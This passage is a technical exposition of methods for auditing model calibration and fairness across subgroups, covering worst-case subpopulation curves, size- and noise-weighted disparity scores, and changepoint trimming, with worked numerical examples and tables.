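An auditor can also assess a model without listing subgroups or searching for a miscalibrated one. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia define a model's worst-case performance as its highest average loss over any subgroup with at least a share ε of the population. Plotting this loss against ε gives a curve that covers both small and large subgroups. The same definition can be applied to calibration error instead of loss.

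### The worst share of the population

Let μ(x) be the expected loss for people with features x. The worst-case performance at size ε is

W(ε) = max over subgroups A with Pr(X ∈ A) ≥ ε of E[μ(X) | X ∈ A].

The auditor can find the worst such subgroup by ranking everyone by expected loss and taking people from the top until they make up a share ε of the population. This avoids checking each subgroup, of which there can be infinitely many. Swapping one of these people for someone further down can't raise the average, and neither can adding more people, so W(ε) is the average expected loss of this subgroup. If many people tie at the boundary, the subgroup includes only enough of them to reach ε.

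The same quantity has a second formula, which is easier to compute:

W(ε) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(X) − η, 0)] / ε }.

The best η is the cut-off between the worst ε share and everyone else, so the auditor searches for one number instead of a subgroup. The average over that worst share is called the conditional value-at-risk, which financial analysts use to measure losses in the worst cases.

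A low W at ε = 5% means good performance on every subgroup of 5% or more that the chosen features can define, however complicated the rule. The choice of features therefore matters a great deal. With age and race alone, the worst 5% is a mixture of a few broad categories, but with a hundred features it can be a scattered set of people whom no short rule describes.

### The curve for calibration

An auditor can check calibration by replacing the loss with the observed residual, because the average residual among people with features x is their gap. Suppose a model under-predicts risk by 0.40 for 1% of people and by 0.10 for another 9%, and is right for everyone else.

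| ε | People in the worst share | Worst-case average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The 1% with a gap of 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | The same 1%, and 4% with a gap of 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 10% | Everyone with a gap | 0.13 |
| 50% | Everyone with a gap, and 40% without one | 0.026 |

At 5%, for example, the average is (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.10) / 0.05 = 0.16. The tail formula gives the same answer with η = 0.10, since 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 / 0.05 = 0.16.

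By definition, the method pads a small group to reach the given size, which dilutes the group's gap. In a hypothesis test, such padding can trigger an alarm that the auditor didn't intend, but here the curve shows how much padding there is. The value at 5% alone could mean that 5% of people have a gap of 0.16 or that a smaller group has a larger one. The rise to 0.40 at 1% shows that a smaller group has a larger gap.

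Over-prediction needs a separate curve, with the signs of the residuals reversed. Taking the absolute value of each residual would not work, because even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.20 has an average absolute residual of 0.32. Ordinary losses such as squared error have a similar problem. The average squared error of a perfectly calibrated prediction is 0.16 at a risk of 0.20 and 0.25 at a risk of 0.50, so the worst share by squared error can be the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict, even if their predictions are well calibrated.

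Li and colleagues also allow the outcome to be one of the features. For calibration, that would make any model look miscalibrated. For example, among people with a prediction of 0.20, those who had the event would form a subgroup with a gap of 0.80.

### Fixing the acceptable gap instead of the size

Someone still has to decide which part of the curve matters. In an audit of models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues suggest finding the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over and using its share of the data, 5%.

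If there is no natural reference group, they instead look for the smallest subgroup size at which the worst case is still acceptable. This size is the buffered probability with the largest acceptable loss as the threshold, and they call it a certificate of robustness. A smaller value is better because it means only very small subgroups can perform unacceptably.

In the calibration example, a tolerance of 0.05 gives a size of 0.013 / 0.05 = 26%, and a tolerance of 0.20 gives 3%. The auditor has to choose a tolerance anyway, but with this approach doesn't also have to choose ε. A hospital that cares about subgroups of 5% can see that 26% is too large.

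Only 10% of people are affected here, but the size would also be 26% if 13% of people had a gap of 0.10 and nobody had a larger one. The two curves would be identical from 13% upwards, but at 1% the actual curve is at 0.40 and the other would be at 0.10. An auditor who reports the size should therefore also publish the curve.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask the same reverse question about changes in the whole population. They look for the smallest change that would push average loss past a threshold, and argue that analysts can name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible amount of change. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Keeping only a subgroup with prevalence ε gives a divergence of ln(1/ε), or about 3.0 for a subgroup of 5%.

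They also prove that a high threshold makes the answer harder to estimate. For costs that roughly follow an exponential distribution, halving the error takes about four times as much data when the threshold is twice the average cost, and about 16 times as much when it is four times the average. The exact rates don't apply to calibration, because those costs have no upper limit and a residual can't exceed 1.

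### Estimating the curve

The auditor observes each person's loss but not their expected loss, so Li and colleagues estimate the curve in two stages. The auditor first uses one part of the data to fit a model that predicts each person's loss from their features. The auditor then applies the model to the rest of the data and uses its predictions to find the worst share and its average loss.

Averaging the predictions alone would overstate the miscalibration. Suppose the audited model is perfectly calibrated and the auditor's predictions of the gap have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest 5% of these predictions would average about 0.041, although the true gap is zero everywhere.

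Among the held-out people in the predicted worst share, the observed residuals average about zero, so the predictions overshoot by 0.041, and the auditor subtracts that amount. The corrected estimate is essentially the average observed loss among the held-out people whom the first-stage model ranks worst. With cross-validation, called cross-fitting in this setting, the auditor averages the estimates from all the folds. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size even if the first-stage model's error shrinks only with the cube root.

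The correction can't help if the first-stage model ranks people badly. The people it ranks worst are still a subgroup of about the right size, so their true average can't be higher than W(ε). Poor ranking therefore makes the audited model look better than it is. A low, flat curve may mean that the audited model performs evenly, or that the first stage failed to find the people for whom the audited model performs worse.

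### Why small sizes are harder

For finite samples, Li and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as 1/ε. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) gives an equivalent definition of the tail average that helps explain why. W(ε) is the worst average over all populations in which no kind of person is more than 1/ε times as common as in the original. An error in someone's predicted loss can therefore count up to 1/ε times as much as in an overall average. If the predictions are off by 0.005 on average, and all of that error falls on people in the worst share, the estimate of W(ε) is off by 0.01 at ε = 50%, 0.10 at 5% and 0.50 at 1%.

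The smallest acceptable size has the same problem, and its guarantee reintroduces a minimum, because the auditor has to name a size below which they make no claim about precision. The theorem then guarantees that either the true answer is smaller than the named size or the estimate is within a certain percentage of the true answer. That percentage grows as the named size shrinks. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental, because the worst case depends on only a share ε of the data.

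Some loss of precision is to be expected as ε shrinks. Even an auditor who knew who belonged to the worst share would have to estimate their average loss from about εn of the n people in the sample, and the noise in that average is proportional to 1/√(εn). Lowering ε from 5% to 1% multiplies this noise by about 2.2, whereas it multiplies the error bound by 5. For bounded losses, the large-sample standard error that Li and colleagues derive also grows no faster than this noise. The bound's steeper growth is therefore a concern mainly when the sample is too small to predict losses well, and the noise alone doesn't show that this steeper growth is unavoidable.

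### Doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues used the curve to choose between models with similar average performance. The warfarin data covered 4,788 patients, and the loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. Linear regression did about as well as three alternatives, including random forests, at every subgroup size down to 5%, which supports choosing the simplest model. But the loss in the worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average for all patients. Some of that increase would remain even with the best possible model, because the features predict some patients' doses less well than others'.

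In another experiment, they audited models that classify land use in satellite images into 62 categories, using images taken up to 2013. A ResNet-18 network and a model based on CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, both had an average loss of 2.84. In the worst 10%, the loss was 5.05 for the ResNet and 3.47 for the CLIP model. As the curve had indicated, the CLIP model held up better on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy fell from 47% to 45%, while the ResNet's fell from 48% to 40%.

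The size of the difference between the curves is less certain. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues adjusted the confidence of the CLIP model's predictions until its average loss rose from 1.6 to match the other models' losses. This loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the adjustment could have changed the loss in the worst share. The adjustment would not have affected accuracy, because it leaves each image's most likely category unchanged. Li and colleagues also found that the first-stage model seemed to understate the most extreme losses, more so for one of the conventional networks than for the CLIP model.

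### Holding part of the population fixed

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate a similar curve but let the auditor hold the distribution of some features fixed. They examined how a sepsis model would perform if doctors changed which patients they sent for a laboratory test but the patients themselves stayed the same. They therefore took the fraction ε of patients on whom the model performed worst within each combination of demographics and disease status. The resulting subset has the same mix of ages and the same rate of sepsis as the whole population.

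This changes which failures the curve can show. Suppose the model fails only for patients over 80, regardless of which tests they have had. Those patients make up the same share of the subset as of the population, so the model performs no worse on the subset than on the population, even when the subset is very small. The auditor has to let age vary to detect that failure.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also use cross-fitting. For each fold, they predict both the expected loss and the cut-off from the other folds, then correct the estimate with the observed losses. Li and colleagues object that the proof contains errors and that the estimator doesn't seem to remove the bias from the estimated cut-off. Even if the proof has errors, the estimator looks sound when few people tie at the cut-off. A slightly wrong cut-off only adds or removes people whose expected loss is almost equal to it. The tail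 formula is also at its minimum at the right cut-off, so a small error in η hardly changes the result.

The evaluation of the sepsis model used data on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate in the worst-case subgroup reached 23% when the subgroup contained 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subgroup was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it checks only one subgroup size against one hospital.

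Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. A model trained to be robust did significantly better than the standard one at a subset size of 10%, but that subset contains about 1,000 patients, only about 21 of them with sepsis.

### From the worst share to named subgroups

In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present AFISP, a method that identifies which patients are affected as well as producing a curve. They applied it to a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, mostly other illnesses. They chose each worst-performing share of patients by expected loss but reported its AUC, here on a scale out of 1 rather than 100. AUC measures discrimination, not calibration,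 so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

The AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. They set the acceptable level at 0.944, the AUC of a simpler model, and found that the worst share fell below it at sizes of about 10% or less. They then trained a second model to tell the patients in the worst 10% from the rest using short rules, and kept the rules that picked out subgroups with a low AUC. This left 13 overlapping subgroups, including these six:

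| Subgroup | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

All 13 subgroups are much smaller than the 10% share that led to them. A minimum size of 5% of the patients, or 3,050 people, would have excluded all of them, and a minimum of 1% would have excluded six, including the four with the lowest AUCs. Pooling small groups into one large share let the auditors detect them without first setting a minimum subgroup size.

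The evidence is stronger for some of these subgroups than for others. The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for all 13, but these are probably too small, because the confidence interval for patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the acceptable level of 0.944. The paper also describes no separate data for testing the rules. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the four worst subgroups, whose intervals all end at 0.88 or lower. A low AUC may partly reflect how similar the patients are, since patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank.

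For comparison, Subbaswamy and colleagues ran Slice Finder, the search that Chung and colleagues developed, with a minimum of 400 patients per subgroup. It checked 34,716 combinations of up to two feature values and returned 748 subgroups, many overlapping. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that the 748 included all 13 of AFISP's subgroups, but two of the 13 have only 306 and 310 patients, so a strictly enforced minimum would have excluded them.

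In 50 trials on simulated data with one known problem subgroup, Slice Finder found that subgroup about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%. The subgroup contained 25% of the population, so the simulation doesn't show how often either method would find subgroups as small as those in the hospital data.

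## Weighting by size or by evidence in place of a fixed minimum

An audit with a minimum prevalence excludes a subgroup just below the cutoff and gives full weight to one just above it. An auditor can avoid this hard cut by counting every subgroup but giving less weight to those that are small or have little evidence. Some of the proposed weights apply to *parity* (equal selection rates or error rates across groups), which a model can satisfy even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

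### Multiplying the disparity by the subgroup's size

Kearns and colleagues measure parity, not calibration. For selection rates, the disparity is the absolute difference between a subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate. A classifier passes if every subgroup in the chosen collection satisfies

share of the population × disparity ≤ limit.

With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup with 1% of the population can have any disparity, because a disparity cannot exceed 1. A subgroup with 5% can have a disparity of at most 0.20, and one with 50% can have at most 0.02. The classifier that accepts only black men and white women fails by a wide margin, because black women are a quarter of that population and their acceptance rate is 0.50 below the overall rate, which gives them a score of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

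The limit replaces both a minimum prevalence and a tolerance, so the auditor can't set the two separately. To catch a disparity of 0.05 in any subgroup with at least 5% of the population, the auditor needs a limit of 0.0025, as with Collina and colleagues' target error. A subgroup with half the population then fails if its disparity is above 0.005, though few auditors would care about a disparity that small. With a minimum prevalence of 5% and a tolerance of 0.05, both subgroups could have a disparity of up to 0.05.

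In return, the auditor gets a score that is easy to estimate. Suppose a classifier accepts half of a sample of 2,000 people. The standard error of the score is about 0.0056 for a subgroup with half the population and 0.0011 for one with 1%, so small subgroups no longer produce the noisiest scores. Kearns and colleagues prove that, in a large enough sample, the measured score is close to the true one for every subgroup at once, within a margin that doesn't depend on subgroup size. The multicalibration bound from Shabat and colleagues, by contrast, requires a larger sample as the minimum subgroup size shrinks. But the precision applies only to the weighted score. To learn the disparity itself in the 1% subgroup, the auditor has to divide by 0.01, which raises the standard error to 0.11.

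A subgroup and everyone outside it always have the same score, because their differences from the overall rate cancel out when weighted by size. At a limit of 0.01, a subgroup with 1% of the population can never fail, so neither can one with 99%. Calibration gaps don't have this symmetry, because they need not average to zero over the population.

For false positive rates, Kearns and colleagues measure a subgroup's size by counting only its members who did not have the event. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the population and 80% of its members have the event, its size is 1%, and at a limit of 0.01 its false positive rate can be anything. A fixed minimum of 5% of the population would have kept that subgroup in the audit.

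Padding a small group with other people gains nothing under this rule, since there is no minimum size to reach. Adding people whose acceptance rate equals the overall rate raises the share and lowers the disparity in the same proportion, so the score stays the same. The drawback is that a disparity of 0.30 in 4% of people gets the same score, 0.012, as a disparity of 0.05 in 24%.

The product also links auditing to machine learning. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup with a high score is equivalent to finding a rule, of the same kind that defines the subgroups, that predicts the classifier's decisions better than the base rate does. In the example, the rule "accepted if and only if a black man" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly, against 50% for guessing. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve this problem in every case, even for subgroups defined by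 simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems in practice, so auditors can use them to search for subgroups.

### A tolerance and a bootstrap critical value

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, keep the weighting by size but add a tolerance and a hypothesis test. Their method works for almost any average, such as a false positive rate or a squared error. Averaging the observed residual turns the method into a calibration audit. They describe this version, which divides each subgroup into cells by predicted value, but their experiments measure other quantities.

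Each subgroup's score is its share of the sample multiplied by its measured disparity minus the tolerance δ. To find the critical value, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and records the largest increase in any subgroup's score. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the bootstrap distribution, and the critical value, t, is the level that 5% of the recorded increases exceed. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis for every subgroup whose original score is at least t. In large samples, the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%.

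Rearranging the rule shows what it demands of each subgroup:

measured disparity ≥ δ + t / share.

Cherian and Candès call this scaling "sub-optimal for small groups". As a subgroup's share shrinks, the required excess grows as 1/share, which is faster than the 1/√share growth of the noise in the subgroup's average. Suppose t is 0.02 in a sample of 2,000 people with an event rate of 0.20.

| Subgroup's share | Excess needed | Standard error | Standard errors needed |
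|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.013 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 0.089 | 22 |

Two rates can differ by at most 1, so an excess of 2.00 is impossible and the test can never reject for the 1% subgroup. In effect, t is a minimum prevalence, here 2%, that the auditor did not choose. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

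Cherian and Candès accept this because the score is a plain sum, to which each person in the subgroup contributes a fixed amount. If the subgroups are age ranges and all 2,000 people have different ages, there are about two million ranges, but an algorithm can find the one with the largest sum in a single pass through the sorted list. This speed matters because the auditor has to repeat the search for every bootstrap sample. If the auditor divided each score by a noise estimate that depends on the subgroup's size, the result would no longer be a plain sum, and the auditor would have to check the ranges one by one.

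They do offer a rescaled method for auditors who want a confidence bound on every subgroup's disparity. It needs a positive threshold, p*, set to 0.01 in their simulations, but auditors can still get bounds for subgroups smaller than this. Above p*, the width of the bound follows the standard error. Below it, the method stops adjusting the scaling factor to the subgroup's size, because dividing by a number close to zero would make the bootstrap unreliable. As subgroups shrink below p*, the bound soon becomes too wide to use. At half the threshold, it is four times as wide as at the threshold, although the standard error is only 1.4 times as large.

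The paper's appendix includes a rescaled version of the yes-or-no test. If it uses the same scaling factor as the bounds, as seems intended, it overcorrects, because the excess a subgroup needs would rise with its size, in proportion to √share.

### What the bootstrap audits found

In one simulation, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 observations to check a model's intervals, which were built to contain the outcome 90% of the time, across 1,275 ranges of a single feature. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every range spanning a fifth of the feature's values, and at least 83.0% in every range twice as long. Without rescaling, the bounds were useful only for the widest ranges, where they were slightly tighter.

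Another simulation compared the methods' power. The auditor tried to certify that a linear model's squared error was below 0.5 in each range where this was true.

| Share of acceptable ranges certified | 100 observations | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no test | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Bounds without rescaling | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rescaled bounds | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The yes-or-no test did almost as well as the rescaled bounds, despite its poor scaling. One reason may be that even the shortest range held a tenth of the population. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much power the test loses for a subgroup of 1% or 2%.

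Error rates in small samples exceeded the limit that the theory guarantees for large ones. The target rate of false certification was 10%. With 200 observations, the rescaled bounds were wrong somewhere in 19% of 200 trials. In a simulation with constant noise, the yes-or-no test made a false certification in 17% of trials with 400 observations, more than three standard errors above the target, and in about 10% with 1,600.

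Cherian and Candès use a different procedure, with no weighting by size, to flag problems in real data. They divide each subgroup's excess disparity by a bootstrap estimate of its standard error, turn the result into a p-value, and limit the expected share of flags that are false to 10%. They applied the procedure to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using data on 6,781 defendants and about 50 combinations of race, sex and age. Nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 had a false positive rate at least five percentage points above the average.

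They also measured how often defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, which is closer to calibration. The rate was at least five points below the average for women, women under 25, and white women under 25, so the label overstated the risk for these groups compared with other defendants. The procedure's guarantee assumes that each subgroup keeps a fixed share of the data as the sample grows, so the guarantee is least reliable for subgroups with very few members.

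### Dividing by the noise expected under perfect calibration

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) weights subgroups by evidence and measures calibration directly. Its metric starts from the *Kuiper statistic*. To compute it, the auditor orders a subgroup's members by predicted probability and keeps a running total of their observed residuals, divided by the number of members. The statistic is the running total's maximum minus its minimum, counting the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total residual, in either direction, over any unbroken range of predictions.

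Like multicalibration, the Kuiper statistic can detect errors that cancel out in the subgroup's average. If the two halves of a large subgroup get predictions of 0.10 and 0.30 and both have a true rate of 0.20, the running total climbs to about 0.05 over the first half and falls back to zero over the second, so the statistic is also about 0.05.

Feng and colleagues' cumulative score is also a running total, but they order people by a residual model's predictions. The Kuiper statistic needs no residual model, so it needs no training data, but it can only find errors that affect a listed subgroup or a range of predictions within that subgroup.

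If the predictions are right, the running total is a random walk, and the standard deviation of its endpoint is

σ = √(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)) / n,

where the sum runs over the subgroup's n members. For 100 people with a predicted risk of 0.20, σ is 0.04. Chance alone produces a Kuiper statistic of up to about 1.6σ on average. Guy and colleagues divide each subgroup's statistic by its σ, multiply by the σ of the whole population, and report the largest result. The multiplication restores the original scale, so the whole population's own statistic keeps its value.

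If a subgroup's predictions are typical of the population, this amounts to multiplying its statistic by the square root of its share of the population. This weight reduces the statistics of small subgroups less than the one Kearns and colleagues use. An auditor could set the limits so that both rules allow a gap of 0.02 in a subgroup with half the population.

| Subgroup's share | Gap allowed, weighting by share | Gap allowed, weighting by √share | Gap allowed, minimum of 5% and tolerance of 0.05 |
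|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | any | 0.14 | any |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Weighting by √share also penalizes adding people with correct predictions to a miscalibrated group. If a model under-predicts by 0.30 for 4% of people, that group scores 0.060. Adding another 2% with correct predictions lowers the score to 0.049.

### What happens without the noise factor

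Guy and colleagues tested the factor by removing it and reporting the largest unadjusted Kuiper statistic. They used census data on 134,094 Californian households, trained a model to predict which had a tablet computer, and held back a quarter of the data for testing. They then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which adjusts predictions without reversing their order. The metric was the maximum over the whole population and up to 1,000 subgroups, which an algorithm generated by repeatedly splitting the data on randomly chosen features.

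| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population's Kuiper statistic | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Metric with the noise factor | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Metric without the noise factor | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Noise expected in the subgroup behind the row above | 0.204 | 0.186 |

Recalibration removed most of the overall error. The metric fell when it included the factor but rose when it didn't, because without the factor it was determined by whichever tiny subgroup's outcomes happened to be furthest from the predictions.

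Their tests on 10,680 households in Orange County show the same thing. For a model that predicted smartphone ownership, the unadjusted metric was 0.235 after isotonic regression, and the noise expected in that subgroup was 0.234. A different recalibration method made the same model's calibration much worse, raising the statistic for the whole population from 0.02 to 0.41. The metric with the factor rose from 0.03 to 0.43, while the unadjusted metric rose only from 0.35 to 0.47.

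Guy and colleagues conclude that the unadjusted metric is useless. They compare it with the noise expected in a single subgroup, which is not quite the right comparison, because the largest of 1,000 statistics would exceed that noise even for a perfectly calibrated model. A value two or three times the expected noise could therefore be pure chance or partly real. The stronger evidence is that the unadjusted metric barely responded, or moved the wrong way, when calibration changed a great deal.

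The factor does not entirely replace a minimum size, since Guy and colleagues also required at least 10 members per subgroup in all these experiments. They also acknowledge that the weighting can hide small subgroups with serious errors while the whole population is poorly calibrated. In the Californian data, the metric before recalibration was the whole population's statistic, so it did not identify the worst subgroups.

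### Counting only what lies beyond the confidence interval

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), by researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, proposes a score that depends on subgroup size only through the uncertainty of the estimate. The score measures disparities in selection rates or true positive rates, not calibration. Called the *significant excess*, it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For example, if a subgroup's true positive rate is 0.15 below everyone else's, an interval from −0.25 to −0.05 gives a score of 0.05, while an interval from −0.40 to 0.10 gives a score of zero.

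In principle, a subgroup of any prevalence can thus score highly, but a small one needs a disparity large enough to overcome its wide interval. The intervals come from size-adaptive tests that Ferrara and colleagues developed to work for both large and small subgroups.

The Intesa Sanpaolo researchers average the scores over all subgroups, so every subgroup without a certified disparity lowers the average. If one of 35 subgroups has an excess of 0.35 and the others score zero, the average is 0.01. The researchers correct for the number of subgroups when they count violations, but not in the intervals they use for the scores. With 95% intervals, about 10 of 200 subgroups without any disparity would get a positive score by chance.

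They planted a disparity in simulated data to see how much evidence it takes to detect a real one. A large reference group had a true positive rate of 0.85, and smaller groups had a rate of 0.70, a gap of −0.15. They used a related likelihood-ratio test here instead of the intervals.

| Size setting | People in the group | People with the event in the tested data, roughly | Groups in which the test certified the gap |
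|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 or 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 120 | 27 | 52% |
| 120 | 480 | 108 | 95% |

The size settings of 5 and 120 are close to the number of people who provide evidence rather than the full group size, because only people who had the event count towards a true positive rate and the researchers tested on under half of the data. Among the smallest groups, the test certified only slightly more than the roughly 5% it would certify by chance if none had a gap.

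On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the researchers certified an average of 0.3 violations among about 31 subgroups. A score of zero doesn't rule out a disparity, so they recommend treating uncertified subgroups as unresolved and publishing the raw disparities, intervals and group sizes alongside the score. This advice matters more because they also use the idea in training, which then does little or nothing to correct a disparity that lacks evidence.

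### When the noise estimate collapses

Dividing by a standard error is meant to lower the scores of small groups, but a bad estimate of the standard error can raise them. The usual estimate for a rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the rate observed in the group and n is the number of people in it. If r is 0 or 1, the estimate is zero, however small the group is.

Suppose a classifier detects 85% of events overall, and a subgroup has five people who had the event. If the classifier detects all five, the subgroup's observed rate is 1 and its estimated standard error is zero. The standard error of the difference between the subgroup and everyone else then comes only from everyone else. With 10,000 events outside the subgroup, it is about 0.0036, so the difference of 0.15 appears to be 42 standard errors. Yet if the classifier worked equally well for everyone, it would still detect all five about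 44% of the time.

The Intesa Sanpaolo researchers saw this happen when they trained a model on census income data with a penalty based on such a ratio. Groups with observed rates close to 0 or 1 made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty. The researchers avoid the problem by using the likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well one shared rate and two separate rates explain the outcomes. For the five people in the example, its square root is about 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96.

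Cherian and Candès encountered a similar difficulty. Estimating each subgroup's variance separately could make their bounds unreliable in small samples, so they recommend using the variance in the whole sample. Guy and colleagues compute σ from the predictions, not the outcomes. For five people with a predicted probability of 0.85, σ is 0.16 even if all five have the event. It comes close to zero only if the predictions are close to 0 or 1.

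### Three subgroups under each rule

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.20 for each of 2,000 people. Three non-overlapping subgroups have 20, 100 and 600 members, and in each, more people had the event than the model predicted. To compare the rules on calibration, the table replaces each disparity with the measured gap. It uses a tolerance of 0.05 for Cherian and Candès's rule. For the significant excess, it uses a 95% Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width in small groups. For the Kuiper statistic, it treats people with the same prediction as a single step.

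| | 1% subgroup | 5% subgroup | 30% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who had the event | 10 of 20 | 35 of 100 | 156 of 600 |
| Measured gap | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Average gap, with a minimum prevalence of 2% | excluded | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Share × gap (Kearns and colleagues) | 0.0030 | 0.0075 | 0.0180 |
| Share × excess over tolerance (Cherian and Candès) | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
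| Kuiper statistic adjusted for noise (Guy and colleagues) | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Significant excess (*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The evidence of a gap above zero is about equally strong in all three subgroups, so the rankings differ mainly because the rules treat size differently. Weighting by share puts the 30% subgroup first, and it is the only one that fails a limit of 0.01. Subtracting the tolerance puts the 5% subgroup first, because the 30% subgroup's gap of 0.06 barely exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. The noise-adjusted Kuiper statistic is nearly the same for all three. The significant excess puts the 1% subgroup first, because it is on the same scale as the gap and that subgroup's gap is by far the largest.

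Under Cherian and Candès's rule, none of the three subgroups is significant. A normal approximation gives a critical value of about 0.009, and nearly all of it comes from noise in the 30% subgroup. The 5% subgroup would need a gap of about 0.23 to reach that value. The 1% subgroup would need 0.93, which is impossible because no gap can exceed 0.80 when the prediction is 0.20.

The 1% subgroup ranks first by significant excess, but how far that ranking can be trusted depends on how the auditor found the subgroup. Chance alone would produce ten or more events in about 0.26% of subgroups of 20, so in a search of 1,000 such subgroups, uncorrected intervals would put two or three at the top of the list by chance.

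## What a minimum size gains and what it misses

Auditors set a minimum prevalence to keep noisy small groups from dominating a search, but they may then overlook real errors in those groups. The benefit depends on the test statistic, because some statistics already make small groups unlikely to produce the highest score.

### How high a running total climbs by chance

The cumulative score that Feng and colleagues use is easiest to analyse with equal weights. Suppose that every outcome has the same variance and that the auditor ordered the people without using their outcomes. If everyone's true rate is exactly at the edge of the tolerance, the running total is a random walk, and in a large sample it behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version.

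Half of the walks that reach a given height finish above it, so the peak is twice as likely as the final total to exceed that height. In units of the final total's standard deviation, the one-sided 5% critical value is 1.96 for the peak and 1.64 for the final total.

After the walk has covered a subgroup with prevalence p, the standard deviation of its running total is √p times that of the final total. To reach the critical value, the running total must therefore be 1.96/√p of its own standard deviations above zero, which is 8.8 for a subgroup of 5% and 19.6 for one of 1%. With 2,000 people in the test part and an event rate of 0.20, the average gap in the 5% subgroup would have to exceed the tolerance by 0.35. The 1% subgroup would need an excess of 1.75, which is impossible.

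Small groups therefore almost never produce the peak, and leaving them out hardly changes the critical value. A minimum of 5% keeps it at 1.96, and even a minimum of 50% lowers it by less than 0.01.

Weighting people by their predicted residuals lessens this, because a group's influence depends on its share of the total variance rather than of the people. If the predicted residuals fall linearly from the first person to zero for the last, the first 5% of people account for 14% of the variance and need 5.2 standard errors. If the residual model predicts 0.30 for that 5% and 0.03 for everyone else, they account for 84% of the variance and need 2.1. A minimum of 5% then does lower the critical value, but only from 1.96 to about 1.88.

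### Trimming in changepoint tests

An auditor could instead divide each running total by its own standard error, so that small and large groups can be compared on the same scale. Econometricians have long used statistics of this kind to test whether a relationship, such as that between inflation and interest rates, changed at some unknown date. They compare the data before and after each candidate date and take the largest standardized difference. They leave out dates too close to either end of the data, a practice they call *trimming*.

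Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the critical values from a 1993 paper of the same name. The table lists the corrected values at the 5% level when one parameter may have changed. The statistic is a square, so the last column gives the square root of each critical value.

| Share trimmed from each end | Critical value | In standard errors |
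|---|---|---|
| 50% (only the midpoint is tested) | 3.79 | 1.95 |
| 25% | 7.87 | 2.81 |
| 15% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 9.11 | 3.02 |
| 5% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

According to the manual entry for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs these tests, Andrews recommends trimming 15% from each end when the researcher has no better information.

The table can't continue down to zero, because the untrimmed statistic grows without limit as the sample grows. Andrews proved this in 1993, as Hidalgo and Seo note in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*. Each time a group doubles in size, half of its members are new, so its standardized total has another, partly independent chance to be extreme. Growing from 5% of the sample to the whole sample takes 4.3 doublings, whatever the sample size. Growing from one person to the whole sample takes 11 doublings in a sample of 2,000 and 20 in a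 sample of a million.

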